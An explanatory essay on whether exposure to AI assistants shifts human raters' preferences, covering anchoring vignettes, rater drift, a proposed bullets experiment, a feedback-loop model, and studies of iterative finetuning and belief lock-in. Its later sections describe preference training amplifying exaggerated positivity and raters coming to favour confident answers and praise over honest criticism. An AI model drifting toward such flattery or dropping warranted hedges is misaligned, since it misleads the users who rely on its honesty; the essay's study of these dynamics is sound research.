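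Anchor responses from 2024 may look plain next to current ones. Answers about software or the news also go out of date, so questions like the one about the knee are better choices. Raters may remember an item and repeat their old verdict, which hides drift. Anchors show only that a standard has moved, so to connect the movement to chatbot use, the developer would have to record how much each rater uses chatbots.

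Gary King and colleagues proposed *anchoring vignettes* in 2004 as a way to compare survey respondents who use the same scale differently. When asked how much say they had in government, Chinese respondents reported more than Mexican ones, although Mexicans had recently voted a long-ruling party out of power. The researchers also asked everyone to rate the same short descriptions of invented citizens. When they placed each person's own answer relative to that person's ratings of the invented citizens, the order of the two countries reversed.

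For raters, the vignettes would be sample responses. Suppose a rater gives a weak sample 3, a strong sample 6 and a new response 5 in January. In June the same rater gives the samples 2 and 5, and a different new response 4. The June response scored a point lower than the January one, but both scores are two-thirds of the way from the weak sample's score to the strong one's, so the rater has become stricter and the two new responses are about equally good.

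King's method assumes that people use the scale in the same way for the vignettes as for everything else, and that everyone understands the vignettes alike. If raters' taste for bullets is changing, a bulleted sample response breaks the second assumption, because the shift in taste changes how raters see both the sample and the responses it should help to calibrate. Each sample therefore needs both a list version and a paragraph version.

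Health researchers have found that patients' ideas of good health change with illness. In 1999, Sprangers and Schwartz proposed a theory of this *response shift*, in which people may recalibrate their scale, change what they value, or redefine a word such as "health". For raters, these changes would correspond roughly to a new threshold, a new w, and a new belief about what an assistant's answer should look like.

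The usual way to detect recalibration is the *then-test*. After treatment, patients rate their current state and, by their present standards, their state before treatment. For example, a patient might rate her fatigue 5 out of 10 before radiotherapy and 6 afterwards, then look back and rate her earlier fatigue 2. By her present standards, her fatigue rose by 4 points, but recalibration made the rise look like 1 point.

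The then-test's weak point is that it relies on memory. Patients can't feel their old fatigue again and may reconstruct it from their beliefs about the treatment. Raters don't have to remember an old response, because a researcher can show it to them again. For raters, the then-test would help only with things that nobody can replay, such as how well a conversation met a need at the time.

### Drift and ordinary inconsistency

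People who judge the same thing twice often disagree with themselves, even a few minutes apart. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured this by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared twice in every session, with the patients' positions and details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. The 404 people who completed at least three sessions departed from their usual choice about 6% to 20% of the time, more often when the choice was hard.

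Choosing between two chatbot responses to the same question may be harder or easier than that, so the method carries over but the figures don't. Drift makes more raters switch in one direction than the other, while random changes tend to cancel out. Suppose 100 raters compare the same list with the same paragraphs in January and June, and 22 of them change their minds. If 12 switched to the list and 10 switched to the paragraphs, the net change of 2 is well within chance. If 20 switched to the list and 2 switched to the paragraphs, the result would almost never happen by chance. Because 22 raters changed their minds in both cases, the share who changed is not enough to show drift.

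Repeating some response pairs within a session gives a baseline for noise. Any extra inconsistency between sessions has to come from something that changed in the meantime, such as a rater's mood, knowledge or standards.

Noise can also look like a change in taste, because careless choices pull every preference towards 50%. A rater with w = 1 picks the list 73% of the time, and if that drops to 62%, the formula makes it look as though w has halved. To check whether the rater's taste has changed, a researcher can include pairs in which one response contains an obvious error. If the rater used to avoid the error 95% of the time and now does so only 81% of the time, the weight on accuracy has also halved. The rater has then probably become less careful about everything, and their taste for lists may not have changed.

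Keswani and colleagues also found that some people's choices became simpler over the sessions, relying more on whichever detail mattered most to them. They note that this could be fatigue, which a developer should ignore, or a view that had settled with practice, which a developer should respect. They couldn't determine which from the choices alone. The same uncertainty would apply to a rater who gives more weight to formatting in later sessions, since formatting is the quickest thing for a tired rater to notice. Putting the style pairs at the start of each session would make fatigue a less likely explanation.

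### One experiment on bullets

A single trial could combine most of these safeguards. Researchers would recruit 1,200 adults who use chatbots less than once a month and randomly assign 400 to an assistant that answers in lists, 400 to one that answers in paragraphs, and 400 to no assistant. Both assistants would run on the same model, and a second step would set the layout. People with an assistant would ask it at least one question of their own every day for eight weeks. In Zajonc's experiments, ratings had clearly risen by 25 exposures, so 56 days should be enough to show a similar effect.

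Everyone would take the same kind of test at the start, after four weeks and after eight. It would open with 24 choices between a list and paragraphs with the same content, both appearing at the same speed. Eight pairs would be recipes or instructions, where a list should help, and eight would be letters of condolence or similar writing, where it shouldn't. The other eight would give the kind of advice the runner wanted. The pairs would vary by person and session so that nobody could answer from memory, except that four would be repeated within a session to measure noise. A few extra pairs would contain an obvious error.

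Participants would then accept or reject twelve single responses, half in each layout. Finally, they would read four responses in a randomly chosen layout and answer timed questions about them from memory. After week eight, a random half of each assistant group would lose access and agree to avoid chatbots, and everyone would take the test again in week twelve. A separate group of 400 daily chatbot users would take the test once. Because the study would not have assigned their habit, their results would be used only to show how much newcomers differ from habitual users.

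With 400 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference in how often the two groups pick lists would be about three percentage points, assuming that individual rates have a standard deviation of about 20 points, which is a guess. An ordinary difference in bold type on Compar:IA had an effect of about four points, so an effect much smaller than that would probably go undetected.

| Hypothesis | Choices at week 8 | Where the effect appears | Speed and understanding | Single responses | After the break |
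|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure creates a habit | List group picks lists more than paragraph group | Letters as much as recipes | No gain from the familiar layout | Familiar layout passes more often | Gap mostly remains |
| Practice makes a layout more useful | List group picks lists more | Mostly recipes and instructions | Each group does best with its own layout | Familiar layout passes more often where it helps | Gap shrinks slowly |
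| People tire of a layout | List group picks lists less | All tasks | No change | Familiar layout fails more often | Gap closes |
| Only the threshold rises | No difference between groups | None | No change | Both assistant groups reject more than the group without one | Rejections fall back in part |
| Lists are useful to everyone | All groups prefer lists from the start | Mostly recipes and instructions | All groups do better with lists | Lists pass more often where they help | No change |
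| Daily users liked lists already | Random groups stay alike, daily users pick lists more | Anywhere | No change | No change | No change |

More than one row could hold at once, and the choice of tasks helps to separate them. Suppose that after eight weeks the list group picks lists for 54% of the letters and the paragraph group for 46%, while for recipes the figures are 66% and 48%. If habit works equally on every task, it accounts for 8 points of the 18-point gap on recipes, and practice for the other 10. The list group should then pull ahead of the paragraph group on the timed questions when using lists.

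The daily users might still differ from the newcomers by more than eight weeks of exposure can explain. They could have already liked lists, or two years of use could have a larger effect than two months. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations. Because people without a chatbot habit are mostly older, finding no effect also wouldn't show how years of use have affected a 25-year-old contractor.

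## What happens when changed standards train the next assistant?

The experiment on bullets would keep each assistant's layout the same for eight weeks, but real assistants change, partly because developers train them on raters' preference labels. If assistants shape what raters want, the reward model learns the changed standards from raters' labels, and the next assistant, trained with that reward model, shapes raters again. Nobody seems to have followed a convention through the whole loop, but researchers have studied each step separately.

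### A small model of the loop

An invented model shows what the loop could do. Its numbers are illustrations, not estimates. Let x be the amount of bulleting that a rater considers ideal and y the amount that the assistant uses. On this scale, 0 is what the rater wanted before using any assistant, and 1 is what the first assistant does, perhaps because its developer liked bullets. In each round, the rater uses the current assistant and the developer trains a new one. The ideal moves a fraction a of the way towards the assistant's style, and the style moves a fraction b of the way towards the ideal:

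new x = x + a(y − x)

new y = y + b(x − y)

Suppose a is 0.1 and b is 0.3. After one round, the ideal is 0.1 and the style is 0.7. After two, they are 0.16 and 0.52. The gap shrinks by 40% each round, and both approach 0.25. In general, they approach a/(a + b), because the ideal's movement accounts for that share of the gap closed in each round.

The rater is now completely satisfied with the assistant, so a satisfaction survey would show no problem. But the rater's standard has come to include a quarter of the original quirk, which only someone who still wanted a quirk level of 0 would notice.

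The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Change to the model | Where it ends |
|---|---|
| None (a = 0.1, b = 0.3) | Both settle at 0.25 |
| Raters adapt faster (a = 0.3) | Both settle at 0.5 |
| Training responds faster (b = 0.6) | Both settle at 0.14 |
| Raters tire of the style (a = −0.1) | Both settle at −0.5 |
| Raters also move 5% of the way back to 0 each round | Both return to 0, but the quirk takes about 19 rounds to halve |
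| Training also adds 0.02 of the convention each round | Both keep rising, by 0.005 a round |

Faster training reduces the lasting effect because the assistant reaches the rater's ideal before the ideal has moved far. The pull back to 0 represents the influence of everything else raters read, such as books and letters. Even a weak pull eventually removes the quirk, but at two new assistants a year, halving the quirk would take more than nine years. The steady addition could come from a developer who keeps training on another assistant's bulleted text.

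*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) uses similar equations to simulate populations with personal assistants. Each assistant keeps a running average of its user's values, and the user's values move towards that average, their neighbours' values and whatever values work best in current conditions. Users rely more on an assistant that matches them more closely, whether or not it suits the conditions. A user and an assistant can therefore drift away from what works without the user losing trust in the assistant, which the paper calls a trust trap. The model concerns values, not formatting, and the strength of the assistant's influence is an assumption.

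### If raters get bored or stricter

Boredom makes the parameter *a* negative, so the rater's ideal moves away from the assistant's style. The assistant follows and ends up plainer than the rater originally wanted. If raters tire as fast as training responds (*a* = −0.3), the gap never closes, and developers chase a taste that keeps moving. The model probably understates boredom, because it assumes that boredom stops once the assistant matches the rater's ideal, while real people can tire of a style they chose.

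A rising acceptance threshold has no effect on side-by-side choices, so x and y would still meet at 0.25. It can cause problems when developers train on absolute judgments such as thumbs-up clicks. Suppose that in January users approve of 80% of a heavily bulleted assistant's responses. The developer then launches a plainer assistant that the same users would like slightly better in a direct comparison. By June their threshold has risen, and they approve of only 74% of the plainer assistant's responses. A reward model trained on both months' clicks would learn to favor bullets, with a w of about 0.34, even though no rater has that preference. The difference comes entirely from the higher threshold in June.

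### People pick up models' words

The first step of the loop requires people to absorb an assistant's style. The best evidence for this concerns vocabulary. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) studied 737,083 hours of unscripted podcasts, and the paper's latest version covers episodes up to April 2026. They identified the words that GPT models favour by asking the models to edit human writing. For each word, they built a comparison from other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

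In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above its comparison between 13 and 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words that the models favoured most, 28 became more common. "Delve" later fell to 15% below its comparison, while the increases in "boast" and "meticulous" lasted. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid "delve" once it became known as a sign of AI. The fall resembles the boredom row in the table, though people may have avoided the word out of embarrassment.

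Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, found a similar but weaker pattern in 22 million words from 17 podcasts. Of 20 words associated with AI, 14 became more common after 2022 and six became less common, including "crucial", which fell by a quarter. Synonyms of the 20 words showed no overall change. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the rise or the language was changing anyway.

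An experiment by Yakura and colleagues gives clearer evidence of causation. In it, 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". The researchers assigned the chatbot's words at random. After a three-minute break, people described new pictures aloud without the chatbot, using its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. When asked which word they preferred, they picked the chatbot's 63% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if it had no influence. Only 15 people noticed the chatbot's pattern.

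On the scale for preference labels, 63% corresponds to a w of about 0.53, about three times the effect of an ordinary difference in bold type on Compar:IA. This is one of the closest things to a direct test of whether exposure changes taste when content is held equal. But people chose only minutes after the game, and the effect may fade. Choosing a word for a cup also differs from judging whether a response is good.

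### How a shared habit gets into the labels

Developers often treat disagreement between raters as noise that averages out, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) explains why a change that raters share would not average out. The paper is about stressful working conditions and offers a hypothesis without data to confirm it, but its reasoning also applies to habits. Collecting more labels reduces the error if some raters drift towards bullets and others drift away by the same amount, but if most drift in the same direction, more labels only measure the drift more precisely.

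Suppose raters compare 10,000 pairs of responses with the same content, one formatted as a list, and a shared habit has given them a w of 0.2. They then pick the list 55% of the time instead of 50%. The margin of error is about one percentage point, so this is enough data for the reward model to learn a preference that raters may have picked up from the last assistant. Measuring agreement between raters would not reveal the problem, because the shared habit makes them agree more.

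Raters can notice that a style isn't theirs and still approve of it. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. Those who let the model write much of the text rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people without access rated theirs, yet the two groups were about equally satisfied. People with access chose how much to use the model, so the heavy users may have cared less about voice to begin with. A satisfaction score alone would not have shown the differences in creativity and voice.

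Some people also let a model do the judging. A detection tool, which can make mistakes, classified 21% of the reviews at a 2026 machine-learning conference as machine-written, although the conference forbade reviewers to generate reviews with AI. Abdulhai and colleagues compared human and machine-written reviews of the same papers and found that the machine-written ones gave scores a full point higher on average and put less weight on clarity. A rater who let a model judge responses would pass that model's standards to the next assistant, even if the rater's own taste hadn't changed.

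### When each model trains on the last

Even if labels favour the current assistant's style, training might not strengthen that style. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* by giving small models a trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical tone, and training a series of successors.

In one set-up, each new model started from the original and learned to imitate its predecessor's responses. The trait usually persisted or faded. When the researchers used 24 examples to make a model optimistic, its optimism grew over the generations, but with 26 examples it faded almost to nothing. They also repeated one run in which optimism had grown, changing only the random numbers, and none of the ten repeats reproduced the growth. When they trained models on documents instead of chat responses, the trait grew in only 12 of 270 runs. Responses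 also tended to get worse when the trait grew, and one model ended up writing almost nothing but emoji.

Results differed with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains an assistant on preference labels without a separate reward model. Roe and colleagues labelled the latest model's responses as preferred and the original model's as rejected, then repeated the process. When they trained each model from the previous one, traits grew across a wide range of settings, sometimes to the maximum score. Most of the optimistic models still wrote coherently. When they trained each model from the original instead, the growth mostly disappeared.

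In the invented model, the assistant moves towards an ideal and stops. But a preference label records only which of two responses is better, so if the more optimistic response always wins, training keeps adding optimism. The experiment therefore behaves more like the last row of the table, where both numbers rise without limit.

Roe and colleagues built that outcome into their labels by always marking the newer response as the winner, without human raters. Real raters might reject a response once its cheerfulness became absurd. The experiment shows what training can do with a consistent preference for the newest style, but not whether raters have that preference. The researchers advise developers who repeatedly train on user feedback to watch for exaggerated positivity and excessive hedging. Exaggerated positivity seems more likely, since early raters marked down hedges about facts.

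### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study the whole loop in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, but for beliefs instead of style. They use "lock-in" to mean that one set of ideas becomes dominant and persistent while the alternatives fade.

In one mathematical model, several people and one AI try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements and tells the AI what they believe. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and reports the result. People treat this result as independent evidence, but it already includes their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. Something similar could happen to a rater who slightly favours bullet points. An assistant trained on such choices would use bullets, and the rater could take this as evidence that bullets are the proper format.

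Whether the group goes wrong depends on how much the AI trusts each person (λ₁), how much each person trusts the AI (λ₂), and the number of people, N − 1. If (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1, the echo outweighs people's own measurements, and the group becomes confident in a false answer. With 100 people, this happens if both kinds of trust exceed 0.1. Below the threshold, the measurements outweigh the echo and everyone reaches the truth. Having millions of users does not necessarily meet the condition, because people tend to discount each opinion more as a group grows, as Qiu and colleagues note. Taste in formatting has no true value, so only the double counting carries over to it.

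The researchers then used a language model to simulate 100 people. Each simulated person held an opinion on a contested topic and repeatedly consulted an authority that had seen everyone's opinions. On all four topics, the group's opinions gathered near one end of the scale. Unlike real people, the simulated people received no new evidence from outside.

Qiu and colleagues also measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages, using 837,989 conversations from a website that offered free access to ChatGPT's models. Variety fell over the year among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward at each of three model updates, as the hypothesis predicts. Among the most active 1% of users, all six versions of the analysis pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call this early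 evidence, since something else could have changed on the same dates. The ideas people mention are also weak evidence of how they judge responses.

### Remedies and what they cost

Developers could start by recording when each label was made. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that preference datasets often include timestamps but seldom record what raters had been exposed to. Dates show when raters' choices changed but not why. Asking raters about their chatbot use might help explain the change, but it intrudes on their privacy and relies on their memory.

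With dated labels, a developer could give recent ones more weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025, *Right Now, Wrong Then*) adapted DPO to do this by reducing each label's weight by a fixed fraction for every time step of age. At a discount of 0.95, a label 13 steps older than the newest counts about half as much. They simulated drift by changing the reward model that supplied the labels partway through the data. When nearly all the labels had changed recently, their method predicted current preferences up to 20 percentage points more accurately than ordinary methods. When no more than 70% had changed, it did about as well as ordinary DPO.

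A habit would probably change far fewer labels than that. A rise in w from 0 to 0.3 moves the choice between list and paragraphs from 50% to 57%, so discounting old labels would barely improve accuracy. Son and colleagues also treat current preferences as the target, so their method would follow a habit as readily as any other change.

In the invented model, discounting old labels makes training respond faster, so less of the quirk lasts, but it also discards the labels that raters gave before they had the habit. If the developer instead gave those original labels half the weight in every round, x and y would eventually return to 0, with the remaining quirk halving about every 16 rounds. However, the original labels compare old responses, so they may be a poor guide to anything that earlier assistants couldn't do.

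Anchor items measure drift more directly. If paired anchors showed that w for bullets had risen by 0.2, a developer could subtract that amount from the reward for bulleted responses. But raters would have to spend paid time judging responses that aren't used for training. Subtracting the full 0.2 could also overcorrect, since some of the rise may come from raters learning to use lists well.

Including raters who don't habitually use chatbots would keep some outside opinion in the labels. If a fifth of the labels in the invented model always come from such people, whose ideal is 0, the habitual raters' ideal climbs to about 0.23 and then halves every 44 rounds. That is 22 years at two assistants a year, so a small share of newcomers would help very slowly. Developers would also have to keep replacing the newcomers as they gained experience, mostly with older people.

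Roe and colleagues' results suggest a different precaution, starting each round of preference training from the same original model. This prevents small shifts from accumulating across rounds, but the developer has to repeat the useful training every time. It also doesn't change how raters label responses, so those who had come to prefer a style would still rate it higher.

Personalised assistants wouldn't avoid the loop either. Qiu and colleagues argue that they would replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

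### Current taste or a fixed standard

The main reason to follow current users' taste is that they are the people the assistant should help. A fixed standard would preserve the opinions of whoever rated responses when the developer fixed it, such as the roughly 40 contractors who trained InstructGPT. Tomašev and colleagues warn of the same problem with values. In their simulations, an assistant that holds people too strongly to a model of their past can stop them from adapting when conditions change. They also cite the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change what people care about in ways they couldn't have judged beforehand.

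The argument for a fixed standard is that raters can't use their current taste to find a mistake that the assistant caused, such as the quarter of the quirk that survives in the invented model. A few companies supply most people's assistants, so millions of people can come to like the same quirk. Yakura and colleagues worry that this will make people's speech less varied.

Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher whom Tomašev and colleagues discuss, proposes that people should make choices by combining the values of their past, present and expected future selves. A developer could similarly aim for a point between the original ideal of 0 and the later ideal of 0.25. But someone has to decide how much weight to give each ideal, and the labels don't determine that.

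Developers need not make the same choice for every convention. If lists and paragraphs work equally well, a fixed standard for layout would only preserve an older fashion. But developers should keep hedges about facts tied to how likely an answer is to be wrong, even if raters come to prefer confident answers. The same goes for praise. Someone who has grown used to agreement may mark down honest criticism, but still needs to hear when their plan is bad.
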